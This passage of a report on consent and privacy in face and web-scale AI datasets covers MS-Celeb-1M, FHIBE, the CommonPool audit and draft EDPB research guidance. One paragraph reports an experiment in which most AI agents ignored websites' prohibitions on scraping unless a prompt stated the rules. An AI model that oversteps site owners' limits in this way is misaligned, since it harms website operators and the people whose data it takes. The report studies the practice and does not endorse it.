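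People did not have to be very famous to be included in MS-Celeb-1M. More than 90% of the million people listed appeared in fewer than 30 documents, so someone who appeared in 30 or fewer could be among the 100,000 with photographs. According to *Microsoft Celeb* (Harvey, 2021), most of those 100,000 were American and British actors, but a search for "journalist" found 798 people and 69,219 images. The dataset had 107 images of the cryptologist Bruce Schneier and 104 of the filmmaker Laura Poitras.

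Shoshana Zuboff, who wrote a well-known book on surveillance capitalism, was only on the longer list of names. That gave her little protection, because the task encouraged other researchers to find pictures of everyone on that list. Researchers at a laboratory run jointly by SenseTime and a Hong Kong university searched for the names and collected about 7 million images of another 285,000 people.

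Microsoft did not ask the people in MS-Celeb-1M for consent. Those contacted by the Financial Times had not known they were in the dataset. "I am in no sense a public person," the technology writer Adam Greenfield told the paper, in a report that The Irish Times reprinted as *Microsoft quietly deletes largest public face recognition data set*. According to the report, Microsoft took the images under Creative Commons licences that allow academic reuse. But the copyright holder, often the photographer, grants such a licence, so it is not consent from the people shown, just as the OkCupid co-founder's permission to use his site's profiles was not consent from its users.

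An ethics board would probably have changed little, because company-funded research falls outside the Common Rule and a federally funded team could have claimed the exemption for public data.

Microsoft removed MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, soon after the Financial Times reported who was using it. The company said a former employee had run the dataset's website for academic purposes, and that it had retired the site "because the research challenge is over". It gave no ethical reason. Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher, suspected that Microsoft's lawyers were worried about European limits on using biometric data.

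### What researchers used after the withdrawals

In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan tested whether the withdrawals had worked. They followed the two datasets, along with an older collection of news photographs that was still in circulation, through the research literature. They listed each dataset's derivatives, meaning edited versions, relabeled versions, and models trained on the images. They then used Semantic Scholar, a research index, to collect papers citing the datasets or their better-known derivatives. Peng read a sample of 946 papers and recorded which data each one had used.

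| Finding | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the sample | 275 | 276 |
| Uses in papers published in 2020 | 73 | 54 |
| – of the original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| – of a derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| – of a model trained on the images | 0 | 26 |
| Original dataset still online | No copy found | Yes, on two file-sharing and archive sites |
| Derived datasets still available with original images | 2 | 5 |

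The samples covered about a fifth of the papers collected for each withdrawn dataset, so the full totals for 2020 run to hundreds. Some of those authors may have started work before April 2019 or already had a paper under review, so they did not necessarily all ignore the withdrawals. But Peng and colleagues could not count derivatives they had not found, or anything that companies did without publishing it.

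Other examples are harder to explain by publication delays. In October 2019, a conference competition offered entrants a 25-gigabyte download of cropped MS-Celeb-1M faces, with prize money from Huawei. Harvey reports that the following month, Microsoft researchers posted a paper that used the dataset to train a system for analysing facial movements, and that they released a smaller version of the images with it.

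The Duke footage also still appears in research sources. A German research library catalogues one derived dataset, *DukeMTMC-Re-ID* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2024), with a permanent identifier, which makes it easier to cite. A survey of tracking research, *Multi Camera Connected Vision System with Multi View Analytics* (2025), still describes the original dataset among the field's datasets.

### How consent and licence terms get lost

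Researchers who withdraw a dataset can delete only their own copy. Anyone who has already downloaded it can crop the pictures, add labels and publish the result under a new name with a new paper. The most popular Duke derivative, DukeMTMC-ReID, is a cropped version for matching pictures of the same pedestrian across cameras. Of the 142 sampled papers that used it, 63 cited the derivative's paper but not the original, so their readers had no direct link to the Duke study or to news of its withdrawal. A trained model is even further removed from the original dataset, since people can share it without any image files that someone could find and ask to have deleted.

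The licences also did little to control how the datasets were used. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M allowed only non-commercial research and banned redistribution. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub repositories that had released models trained on the dataset. Three kept a non-commercial restriction, nine had licences that permit commercial use, and nine had no licence. It was also legally unclear whether a restriction on images applies to a model trained on them. The available derivatives of DukeMTMC kept their non-commercial terms, but such terms don't exclude armies or police forces. When Duke and Microsoft closed the datasets' websites, the official copies of the licences disappeared too.

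Consent is even harder to preserve than a licence once a dataset has been copied. If someone filmed walking past the chapel had written to Tomasi in 2020 asking to be removed, he could have erased them from his own files but not from other people's copies. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation*, a 2020 paper on building datasets of people, adds that people who agree to be in a dataset have not necessarily agreed to every use of it. The Duke footage, for example, was collected to study movement but was soon used for face recognition.

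A clearer withdrawal would have helped. Neither team asked others to stop using the data, and Tomasi's explanation appeared in a student newspaper rather than on the dataset's page. The makers of Tiny Images, another withdrawn dataset, did ask researchers to stop using it and delete their copies. Peng and colleagues also want conferences to require authors to check whether their data have been withdrawn. This may be their most useful proposal, because a conference can reject a paper long after the dataset's creators have lost control of the files. It would not affect companies that never publish. Deleting every copy also has a drawback, since outsiders may need the images to understand the systems trained on them.

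### What researchers thought in 2020

Raji and Fried examined more than 130 face datasets spanning 43 years and found that face researchers had largely given up earlier consent practices as their systems needed more data, according to Biometric Update's *Datasets behind face biometrics reveal fields’ ethical backslide*.

In 2020 the journal *Nature* surveyed 480 researchers in facial recognition, computer vision and AI, two-thirds of them from Europe and North America. ID Tech Wire reported that respondents showed little consensus about the field's practices, and that the collection of face data was one of the main points of dispute. About four in ten wanted a ban on real-time face recognition in public places, according to Biometric Update's *Ban public real-time face biometrics, 4 in 10 researchers say*.

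Some survey respondents accepted research on vulnerable groups as long as the people studied consented. Consent is hard to verify when those people live under heavy state surveillance, and journals have retracted papers that used the faces of minorities in that situation. The survey covers the views of researchers in 2020, not those of the people in the pictures, and many of the researchers worked in a field that relied on data collected without consent.

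### Sony's alternative

In 2025 Sony's AI research division published the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset built on consent from the start. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes its 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. Developers can use the dataset to test whether image software works equally well for different groups.

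Sony hired outside companies to recruit people online. Participants had to be adults and pass a short English test. According to the *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), they could not live in mainland China, in countries under US sanctions, or in California, Illinois, Texas or Washington. Illinois, Texas and Washington have laws specifically on biometric data, which may explain why those three states were excluded.

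Participants had to receive at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to people in the photographs was 12 times the minimum. Payments that large can be hard to refuse, and 71.5% of the images came from lower-middle-income economies. Sony tried to limit the pressure by banning bonuses for recruiting friends. Participants could also withdraw later and keep the money, which makes the payment less of a concern.

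Before signing, people learned that their photographs and details such as age and ancestry would be public, though their names would not. Sony warned them that strangers might misuse the pictures, for example to make deepfakes. Anyone who appeared alongside them had to sign too. The team used an image generator to paint over bystanders completely. Blurring only faces, as the makers of some web-scale datasets do, can leave a tattoo or birthmark visible. An outside ethics board approved the project before collection began.

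People can withdraw some or all of their data by email or through the website, and Sony has promised to handle requests within 30 days. It then publishes a new version without those images and tells everyone who downloaded the old version to delete it. Sony can contact these users because they must register and state what they want the data for, whereas Duke did not know who had its footage. Sony still has to trust users to delete their copies. Participants also accepted that withdrawal cannot affect publications or software that others have already made with their data.

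Even with signed forms, Sony could not be certain that everyone had consented. The team removed 5,855 images because of problems with consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because the person who submitted them might not have been the person shown. It then searched by hand for 400 of the remaining people and found 14 online. The team removed those 14 as a precaution, although a match does not prove that someone stole the picture. It did not search as thoroughly for everyone else, so a few dozen similar cases may remain. Xiang and colleagues suspect that fair pay attracted some of the fraud.

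### Consent for testing and for training

FHIBE is good evidence that test datasets can be built with consent. Xiang and colleagues compared it with 27 datasets that researchers had used to check for bias. Most of these came from scraping, seven had been withdrawn, and only four mentioned consent. MS-Celeb-1M had nearly a thousand times as many images as FHIBE and about fifty times as many people, but a test doesn't need to be that large. The people in FHIBE also described themselves, so researchers did not have to guess anyone's ancestry or gender from a photograph.

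With those details, the team found that three systems for checking whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns. The team traced much of the gap to greater variety in their hairstyles, which suggests a way to fix it without collecting more women's faces. Two of the systems were ArcFace and FaceNet, and Peng and colleagues had found public versions of both trained on MS-Celeb-1M. The versions Sony tested may have been trained on other images, but testing a system on images collected with consent does not mean that it was trained on such images.

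The photographs are also less varied than scraped ones, with people usually close to the camera and in the middle of the frame. Many systems did better on FHIBE than on scraped test sets, so a good FHIBE score may overstate how well they work elsewhere.

Sony's terms prohibit using FHIBE to train AI, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. Users also may not re-identify anyone, redistribute the images, or test tools for law enforcement or emotion recognition. These limits match what participants agreed to, but they mean that FHIBE does not test consent for training in general.

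Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 images, or $10.75 each, and kept little more than a third of them. Checks, legal work and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, not counting the time of 25 staff. At the same price and rejection rate, a dataset of 10 million usable images would cost around $300 million before any checks. A large company could conceivably pay that, but a university laboratory could not. Later projects should be cheaper because they can copy Sony's methods, and a narrow system may need far fewer images. Still, Xiang and colleagues write that nobody has yet worked out how to collect data this way at the scale training requires.

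Withdrawal from training data would remain difficult even if the money were available. When someone leaves FHIBE, a developer can delete their pictures and rerun the test on the updated dataset. If a model had been trained on those pictures, the developer might have to retrain it to remove their influence, and do so again each time another person withdrew.

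## DataComp CommonPool: personal data in a web-scale training set

Sony paid people for the photographs in its test dataset, but developers mostly train image models on pictures scraped from the web. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) released one of the largest public collections, CommonPool, in *DataComp*. It contains 12.8 billion links to images, each with a short text. The team wanted researchers to compete at choosing training data while using the same model and computing budget. Nobody asked the people in the pictures for their consent. When other researchers examined a small part of CommonPool in 2025, they found images of passports, credit cards and real people's résumés.

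### From a web archive to a table of links

The non-profit Common Crawl has copied web pages since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot about once a month. The DataComp team went through the snapshots from 2014 to 2022 and extracted the address of each image that came with alt-text, the description that a website attaches to a picture for screen readers and search engines. This gave 88 billion image-text pairs. The team tried to download about 40 billion of the images and got 16.8 billion.

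Software then discarded about 19% of the pairs as sexually explicit or otherwise unsafe. It also removed pictures that closely resembled those in the tests the team would use to grade models. The team randomly picked 12.8 billion of the remaining 13.1 billion pairs. It published a table of links, texts and technical details, but not the pictures. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a script that scrapes them again from the original websites.

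| Step | Who decides | Where agreement could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uploads a picture | The uploader, who may not be the person shown | The person shown could agree to that use |
| Common Crawl copies the page | Common Crawl and the website | The website can tell crawlers to stay away |
| The team selects images | The DataComp team | The team could notify people or leave their pictures out |
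| A user downloads the images | The user and the website | The website can refuse, or the uploader can delete the picture |
| A developer trains a model | The developer | The developer could leave out pictures of people |

If anyone asked the person in a picture for consent, it was probably when the picture was uploaded, and only for its use on that website. Someone who gave a newspaper a photograph for an article in 2016 could not have foreseen that it might be used to train an image generator.

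CommonPool's developers copied most of this method from LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs that Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built for the German non-profit LAION. The image generators Stable Diffusion and Midjourney were trained on parts of it. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it, and released a cleaned version in August 2024.

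### A research dataset with a commercial licence

Gadre and colleagues describe CommonPool as a research artifact. They write that nobody should use it in software that makes decisions about people, and they do not condone military or surveillance uses. But they released the table under a Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which lets anyone use it commercially if they give credit. The licence doesn't cover the pictures, which belong to other people.

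LAION-5B had the same mismatch. Its makers advised "academic use-only" and warned against putting models trained on it into products, yet they chose the same licence. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, was one of the dataset's two sponsors. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M had at least prohibited commercial use, though many people ignored the ban.

By the time of the 2025 audit, users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. These are counts of downloads rather than people, and companies seldom disclose their training data, so nobody knows how many products depend on CommonPool. Some people who reported problems with the download software said they were working for a company.

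A good argument for publishing such a dataset is that outsiders can check whose pictures are in it, as they could with CommonPool. OpenAI never released the 400 million pairs it used to train CLIP, an influential model that links images with text, so outsiders cannot check those. However, a licence limiting CommonPool to research would also have allowed the check.

### How the auditors searched 12.8 million samples

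In April 2025, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) downloaded the smallest version of CommonPool for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*. This version contains 12.8 million links, a random 0.1% of the whole. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. The auditors used software to read text in the images and a Microsoft tool to flag names, identity numbers and similar details. The tool made many mistakes, often flagging random digits as account numbers, so the auditors checked the flagged samples by hand before counting them.

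CommonPool contained credit cards with security codes, driving licences, passports and social security numbers. One picture showed an unconscious child in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and condition in the caption. In 142 samples, the text gave someone's full name along with their religion, race or sexual orientation, and 139 of these also showed a face. Some photographs carried hidden camera data, including the exact location where they were taken.

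To find real people's résumés among templates and fakes, the auditors first searched for images containing words such as "resume" or "cover letter", which gave 3,634 images they could download. They removed those that were illegible, obviously fake or not résumés, which left 805. Then they searched for each person online. They counted a résumé as real only if a public LinkedIn profile, Facebook page or news report had the same name and matched at least three other details, such as a middle name, job title, city, school or graduation year. They confirmed 168 résumés this way.

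Most of the 168 résumés included a phone number, an email address and a postal address. Some included a disability, a criminal record check, or the birth dates of the person's children. Others listed contact details for referees, who may not have known that the résumé was online. Many of the images came from Bing's image servers and Pinterest, so the people who wrote the résumés had not necessarily put them there.

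The auditors' ethics board decided that their study, including the LinkedIn searches, was not human subjects research because the dataset came from the web. The people on the résumés therefore had no say in the dataset or in the study that identified them. The auditors still kept the images on a secure server, and when they described examples, they reworded the captions and changed details so that readers could not find the originals.

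### From 168 résumés to at least 136,000

The sample held one in every thousand links, so its 168 confirmed résumés give an estimate of about 168,000 in the full dataset. Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number. For rare items like these, the standard error of a count is roughly its square root, which is about 13 here, so the standard error of the full estimate is about 13,000.

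An ordinary 95% confidence interval would extend 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 143,000 to 193,000. Hong and colleagues made several estimates at once, which raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true value, so they widened every interval with a Bonferroni correction. The corrected interval extends about 2.5 standard errors in each direction, from 136,000 to 200,000, and "at least 136,000" is its lower end.

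The interval accounts only for sampling error. The search missed résumés without the English keywords, and the auditors left out 637 legible ones because they could not match them to anyone online. If all 637 were also real, the estimate would be 805,000. But the estimate is of images, not people, and 20 of the 168 résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so the number of individuals is lower.

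The auditors estimated missed faces in a similar way. CommonPool's download script blurs every face found by SCRFD, a free detection program. The auditors ran a second detector, Amazon's Rekognition, on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, Rekognition found a face and SCRFD found none. The auditors looked at all 1,445 and saw real human faces in 854, while the others were drawings or false alarms. At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 109 million images with missed faces, with an interval of 100 to 119 million.

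This estimate also misses some faces, such as those that neither program detected. But in most of the 854 images, the faces were smaller than 400 square pixels (about 20 by 20), so many of the people would be hard to recognise. Only 52 images had a name in the picture or caption, and 48 clearly showed a child under 13. The 100 million figure is good evidence that the blurring was incomplete, but it does not mean 100 million people are easy to identify.

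Hong and colleagues also question whether the data counts as public. California and Oregon exempt publicly available information from their privacy laws, and the Common Rule exempts it from most requirements. Under one part of the states' exemption, a business needs a reasonable basis for believing that the person lawfully made the information public. The auditors argue that automated collection of billions of links cannot meet this test, because it doesn't check who posted a picture or why. Their argument seems right for a leaked passport but weaker for a news photograph, since both states also exempt widely distributed media. California's law probably doesn't apply to the academics who compiled CommonPool, because it covers only for-profit businesses.

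### What NeurIPS asked of the authors

The DataComp paper appeared in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, notes that many ethics guidelines exempt public datasets from review. A conference may therefore be the only outside body that considers the ethics of work with such datasets.

NeurIPS adopted a code of ethics in April 2023 (Bengio, Luccioni and Raji, *Announcing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics*, 2023). Under the code, authors who create a dataset of real people should ask those people for explicit consent or explain why they could not. They should also expose as little identifying information as possible unless people have agreed. Authors without a formal ethics process can arrange an informal one, for example with colleagues.

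Authors also state on a checklist whether they have discussed how they obtained consent, but answering "no" is not in itself a reason for rejection. Ethics reviewers examine the papers that other reviewers flag. NeurIPS's *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023) told them to consider whether a board had approved any research on human subjects, and whether authors had asked the "data owner's permission". That owner may not be the person in the picture, as with the licences for MS-Celeb-1M's photographs.

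Reviewers flagged 395 papers for ethics review in the main track of NeurIPS 2023, including 91 over privacy and security and 53 over possible breaches of the new code (NeurIPS, 2023). A flag does not mean that a paper broke the rules. The figures exclude the separate datasets track, where DataComp appeared.

Gadre and colleagues answered the standard questions about consent and review in a datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was made. They wrote that they had not notified anyone and that no formal ethics review had taken place. Instead, they relied on two judgments about LAION-5B. The University of Washington had told LAION's team that their work did not need board review, because the data were public and the team did not intervene in anyone's life. NeurIPS reviewers had found no serious ethical issues with LAION-5B.

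Neither judgment concerned CommonPool, which was more than twice as large as LAION-5B. LAION had to take LAION-5B offline in December 2023, the month of the conference, which made the second judgment look much weaker. The DataComp team had some reason to think its dataset was safer, since it removed images flagged as explicit, while LAION had mostly labelled them.

The team answered the question about consent by saying that it respected websites' instructions to crawlers, and that it filtered images and blurred faces because people might not have agreed to have their pictures uploaded. It did not explain why it had not asked anyone for consent, although the code requires an explanation. The reason is obviously that nobody could contact everyone in billions of pictures. But if size is an acceptable explanation, the code's consent requirement is weakest for the largest datasets. The code would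 be more useful if it also required authors to explain why they needed pictures of people at all.

### Does blurring faces cost much?

The DataComp team's experiments suggest that models lose little accuracy when developers blur faces in the training images. The team trained models on the same images with and without blurring, then tested how well they recognised objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures.

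| How the team selected the images | Accuracy without blurring | Accuracy with blurring |
|---|---|---|
| English text and a fixed minimum match between image and text | 20.9% | 19.6% |
| Best-matching 30% of pairs | 28.7% | 28.2% |

Average scores across all the team's tests fell by only 0.3 percentage points in both cases. The training runs were fairly small, and the models only had to classify images. The team expected blurring to do more harm to image generators, which may need to produce faces.

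For many uses, then, developers would lose almost nothing by blurring faces, which weakens the argument that they need identifiable people. But blurring is a poor substitute for consent. It leaves names in captions, and it did not hide the text of the résumés. Users can also turn it off with one setting, and the table lists the position of every face the software found, so someone could use the table to collect faces.

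### Can a website agree on a person's behalf?

Schuhmann and colleagues at LAION make the most direct case for relying on robots.txt, a file that specifies which pages of a website automated visitors may copy. They followed these files and concluded that "users consent to their sites being crawled", but acknowledged that people in the photographs might not have agreed to the upload.

Allowing crawlers is weak evidence of consent, even from website owners. For most of the period CommonPool covers, a site that allowed crawlers was mainly agreeing to appear in search results. Obeying robots.txt is also voluntary. Common Crawl obeys it, but Hong and colleagues found that CommonPool's download script does not check the current file before fetching images. The script honours only instructions attached to individual images, so the datasheet's assurance was only partly correct. Of the links that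 failed in the audit, 19% failed because the website refused the request, but the captions stayed in the table.

Many websites began restricting crawlers in 2023. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari et al., 2024), a study by the volunteer researchers of the Data Provenance Initiative, examined 14,000 web domains whose text developers use to train language models. Within a year, robots.txt files had closed off about 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used collection of web text, and 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4. CommonPool's snapshots end in 2022, so they predate nearly all of this change.

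By 2026, most popular websites prohibited scraping. Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026), in *SCRAPEBENCH*, classified 1,895 of the most visited English-language sites:

| Where the website prohibits scraping | Websites |
|---|---|
| Terms of service only | 1,024 |
| Robots.txt only | 101 |
| Both | 501 |
| Neither | 269 |

A crawler that reads only robots.txt would therefore miss the prohibition at 1,024 of these sites. The figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024, which measured amounts of text and covered many smaller sites. Imperial and colleagues also left out sites with conditional rules.

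They then told six AI agents to scrape each site's landing page. When the prompt didn't mention the rules, five of the six complied with a prohibition less than 5% of the time. When it included the full rules and a legal warning, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro complied about 86% of the time. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment suggests that a website's rules have little effect unless someone tells the agent about them.

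Longpre and colleagues warn that stricter obedience to websites' crawling restrictions would make training data less varied and less up to date, and would also affect academics and archives. It also wouldn't necessarily give users more say over their posts, since a company may block crawlers because it wants to sell those posts to an AI developer.

### Asking to be removed

Personal opt-outs at least give the choice to the person concerned. Hugging Face, which hosts CommonPool's table, works with Spawning AI, a service that lets people search the dataset and ask for removal. The DataComp team also accepts requests through LAION's website.

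To use either, a person must learn that the dataset exists and then find themselves among billions of links. LAION's search tool for its own dataset is no longer online, and strangers could also have used it to look for people. One person who found their medical records in LAION-5B asked for them to be removed. A member of LAION's team replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

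That answer had some basis, because LAION distributed links rather than pictures. If a website deletes an image, later users of the dataset cannot download it. This is an advantage over MS-Celeb-1M, whose pictures kept circulating long after Microsoft had withdrawn them. However, deletion does not affect earlier downloads or models already trained on the image, and it does not remove copies on other sites. For example, the auditors traced one social security number to a social media account in the person's own name, but the picture in CommonPool came from a different site.

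An opt-out is better than nothing for someone who knows about a dataset, but it should not count as evidence that everyone else agreed.

### Training on openly licensed text

Another approach is to use only material whose owners have allowed reuse. The Common Pile, which Kandpal, Lester and colleagues released in 2025, contains eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it openly licensed or in the public domain. The team trained two seven-billion-parameter language models on it. These models performed about as well as Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which used similar computing budgets but unlicensed text.

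This is the strongest evidence that developers can train a useful model without scraping everything they can reach. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and the best models of 2026 use far more data, so the result does not show that developers could build those models this way. The result also concerns text, so it is little evidence about the images that CommonPool provides.

Open licences solve a copyright problem more than a consent problem. The Common Pile includes online discussions and chat logs, and the people who wrote them may never have considered AI training when they accepted a site's licence. The licence also does not come from the people a text describes. Still, the makers of the Common Pile had to establish where each source came from and on what terms it was available, which the makers of CommonPool could not do for billions of links.

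### Stanford's review before funding

The DataComp dataset was already online when NeurIPS reviewers saw the paper. Stanford University has tried reviewing projects earlier, through its Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply for certain grants must describe the risks their project poses to society, state a principle for reducing each risk, and explain how they will apply it in their design. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and may ask for changes. The university does not release the money until the review is complete.

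The panel can review projects that involve no human subjects and consider the long-range harms to society that US ethics boards should leave out. For a project like CommonPool, it could have asked for a research-only licence, a better face detector or a search for identity documents before the table's release.

*Ethics and Society Review* (Bernstein, Levi and colleagues, 2021) reports on the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals for AI research. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. These results are encouraging, but the respondents' funding depended on the process. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the finished projects caused less harm.

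The review also covers only researchers who need that money. Two companies sponsored the work of LAION's volunteers, so such a panel would never have reviewed it. Other funders, including the public agencies and companies that supported DataComp, could adopt the same condition, but a company that pays for its own dataset would have to impose the review on itself.

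## European data protection law: research without consent, under conditions

Unlike the US rules on research, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both companies and universities, whoever funds the work. It covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, even if that information is already public. Anyone who uses such data needs a legal basis under the GDPR. Consent is one such basis, but researchers can often rely on another.

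In 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, drafted guidance on research and on scraping. *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* cover public and private research. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* cover only private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or sound.

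Both texts are consultation drafts, so the final versions may differ. The consultation on the research draft ran until 25 June, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026), and the EDPB took comments on the scraping draft until 30 October. The GDPR is in force, but the drafts are only the EDPB's proposed interpretation of it.

### Agreeing to a study and agreeing to data use

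Ethics boards ask for informed consent to protect people's dignity and integrity. The EDPB distinguishes this from consent as a legal basis for processing personal data, and points out that the GDPR does not require people's consent to take part in research. A study can therefore meet the ethics board's standard but not the GDPR's, or the reverse.

When a university relies on consent as its legal ground for using health data, the GDPR requires that consent to be explicit. If volunteers sign a form agreeing to an interview about depression, and the form never separately asks about the use of their health data, their signatures do not meet this requirement. The university needs a form that asks for explicit consent to use the data, or another legal ground. One form can contain both requests if people can clearly tell them apart.

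In one example from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), a private research institute collects public social media posts to study how people write a dialect. After analysing the risks and adding safeguards, the institute relies on legitimate interest, a legal basis that doesn't require consent but does require it to weigh its interest against the rights of the people concerned. The study is lawful although nobody agreed to take part, but an ethics board could still object to it.

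Sometimes consent is the wrong legal basis. Prisoners, school pupils and unemployed people may not feel free to refuse, and the EDPB advises researchers not to rely on consent if they have any doubt about this. Researchers who use a different legal basis can still ask people whether they want to take part, as an extra protection, but then have to respect the answer.

### The six marks of genuine research

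The GDPR is more lenient towards scientific research than towards most other uses of data, which gives companies a reason to call their work research. The EDPB would presume that a project is research if it meets six conditions:

- the researchers work systematically, using the methods of their field;
- they follow its ethical standards;
- other people can check the results, normally through peer review and publication;
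- the researchers are qualified, and free to choose their questions and publish their findings;
- the project aims to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, even if it also serves a commercial interest;
- it could contribute to scientific knowledge or apply existing knowledge in a new way.

A project that doesn't meet some of these criteria can still qualify as research, but the organisation has to justify it. In one example that counts as research, a start-up joins a university to study bias in generative AI, submits the project to the university's ethics board and publishes a peer-reviewed paper. A retailer that analyses its customers' purchases for its own marketing is not doing research, even if its statistical work is careful.

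Missing consent can have legal consequences through the ethical condition. The EDPB counts consent to take part among the relevant ethical standards, and observes that it is now common outside medicine too. A team that ignores its field's rules on consent therefore weakens its claim to the GDPR's research provisions. But the condition depends on what each field expects, so it protects people most in disciplines that already take consent seriously. Researchers who use Twitter data seldom ask users for consent, so one who doesn't ask may be following the field's normal practice.

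### Reusing data for research

Under the GDPR, an organisation that collects data for one purpose normally cannot use them for an incompatible one. The law presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose. If a dialect institute that collected posts for one study later wants to use them to develop a spelling app for a second study, it can skip the compatibility test. Organisations that pass data to researchers can also skip the test, as can the researchers who receive the data.

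This presumption is hard to reconcile with contextual integrity, since the reason someone shared the information no longer decides whether reuse is compatible. The institute still needs a legal basis for the second study. It can often keep the original one, unless that was consent, because people who agreed to one use have not agreed to every later one. People's expectations also count when the institute weighs its interest against theirs, although the EDPB says genuine research often carries significant weight.

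As under the Common Rule, researchers who can reach people in advance may ask for broad consent to future studies. Describing those studies as "scientific research" is too vague, but "cancer research" or "criminology" is specific enough. In one example, patients at a network of university hospitals agree to research in several named medical disciplines. The hospitals collect new data for five years and then ask for consent again. An independent ethics committee reviews each project, and patients can follow the projects through a website or newsletter.

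With dynamic consent, researchers ask participants for consent again as each new project or stage becomes known. This suits long studies in which researchers and participants stay in touch. It is also the fallback when a new project would go beyond what people expected when they gave broad consent.

Neither method helps much with scraped posts, because both require researchers to ask people before using their data. Companies whose users have accounts have less reason not to ask. The EDPB describes a chain of fitness studios that asks new members whether it may share their coded data for sports medicine research. Membership does not depend on the answer, and the chain asks those who agree to renew their consent every three years.

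### Sensitive data that people have made public

The GDPR prohibits using data about health, sexual orientation, political opinions and certain other subjects unless a specific exception applies. Researchers need such an exception in addition to a legal basis. The rule also covers sensitive facts that someone could infer from ordinary data.

One exception applies to data that the person has "manifestly made public". It is much narrower than the US exemption for publicly available information. The person must have taken a clear action intended to make the information accessible to the general public. A researcher who wants to use social media posts should check the platform's settings and confirm that users actively choose to post publicly and understand what that means. A photograph that reveals someone's illness does not qualify if a friend posted it.

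The EDPB applies this test to a private institute's study of social media and young adults' psychological wellbeing. The institute finds that profiles on the platform become public only when users change a setting, so it can use the health information in public profiles without consent. As further protection, it replaces direct identifiers with codes, tells users about the study through the platform and lets them object.

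The exception covers only what the person disclosed, so someone who has mentioned one illness in public has not made the rest of their medical history public. This is a problem for AI research that predicts sensitive facts, because a person who posts about sleeping badly has not disclosed a diagnosis that a model infers from the post.

National laws provide another exception for research, if they require suitable safeguards. The EDPB lists examples from Denmark, Germany, Finland and other countries, including a Swedish law on the ethical approval of research on humans. The rules on using sensitive data in research can therefore differ between European countries.

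### Telling people, and when researchers need not

Even when researchers don't need consent, they normally have to tell people that they are using their data. Someone who knows about a study can object to it, which makes this duty the nearest thing to a choice that many people in scraped datasets will get. A researcher who got the data from somewhere else may skip individual notices in a few situations:

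- telling people is impossible, for example because reasonable efforts have turned up no contact details;
- it would take disproportionate effort, given the number of people, the age of the data and the difficulty of finding current addresses;
- it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it;
- a law already regulates the disclosure and ensures that people receive equivalent information, or the researcher has a legal duty of secrecy.

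The EDPB wants researchers to interpret these exceptions narrowly. It suggests that researchers may be justified in skipping individual notices when the data is more than ten years old, but not if they could easily get most people's addresses from a public register. Researchers who cannot contact everyone should still publish a notice on a website, in the press or through an organisation that represents the people concerned.

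The exception for research that would be impaired by notifying people permits some covert studies. In one example, researchers examine reports of suspected child abuse. If the suspected abusers were notified, they would object and the study would fail. The researchers get ethical approval, replace names with codes and store the data securely. The EDPB calls research without individual notice a serious interference with people's rights, acceptable only when strictly necessary. Researchers can inform people later, once notice would no longer harm the study.

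People can ask researchers to delete their data. Researchers may refuse if deletion would make the study impossible or seriously impair it, but this is hard to argue when the person is one of thousands in the study. In one example, a developer who had changed his first name wanted his old one removed from a study of how a piece of open-source software developed. The researchers could refuse because the study depended on an accurate record of who had worked on the software.

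### Safeguards during and after the study

All research that uses the GDPR's special provisions needs safeguards, whatever its legal basis. If a study can work with anonymous data, researchers must use them. Otherwise they should pseudonymise the data by replacing direct identifiers with codes and keeping the key separately. They may use directly identifying data only when strictly necessary. The EDPB also suggests ethics review, secure systems from which nobody can download the data, contracts that ban re-identification, and an unconditional right to object.

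Publication needs its own justification. The EDPB considers publishing directly identifying data normally appropriate only with the person's consent or in certain fields, such as political science research on politicians. The OkCupid release came before the GDPR took effect, but it would fail this test even if the scraping had been lawful.

Under the GDPR, researchers should also consider two things that US ethics boards do not: whether their results could lead to discrimination or stigma, and whether relatives or vulnerable groups could suffer. For genetic research on isolated populations, the EDPB wants an information campaign in the community, which addresses the kind of concern that arose over the Havasupai samples in Arizona. These duties fall mainly on the researchers themselves. The GDPR does not require an outside committee to approve every study, so a careless team could get the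 assessment wrong without anyone noticing until someone complains.

### Scraping for generative AI

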